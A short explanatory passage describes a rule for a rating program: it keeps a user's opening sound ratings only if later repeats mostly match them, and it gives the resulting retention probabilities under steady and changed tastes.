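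A program can wait before deciding whether to learn from the opening ratings. It could store them separately, repeat five of the sounds later in the session, and add the stored ratings to the buffer only if at least four of the new answers match the old ones. If the user's taste hasn't changed and she presses the wrong button 10% of the time, this rule keeps her opening ratings 78% of the time. If her share of yes answers has risen from 30% to 80%, and her old and new answers to the same sound are independent, it keeps them only 7% of the time.
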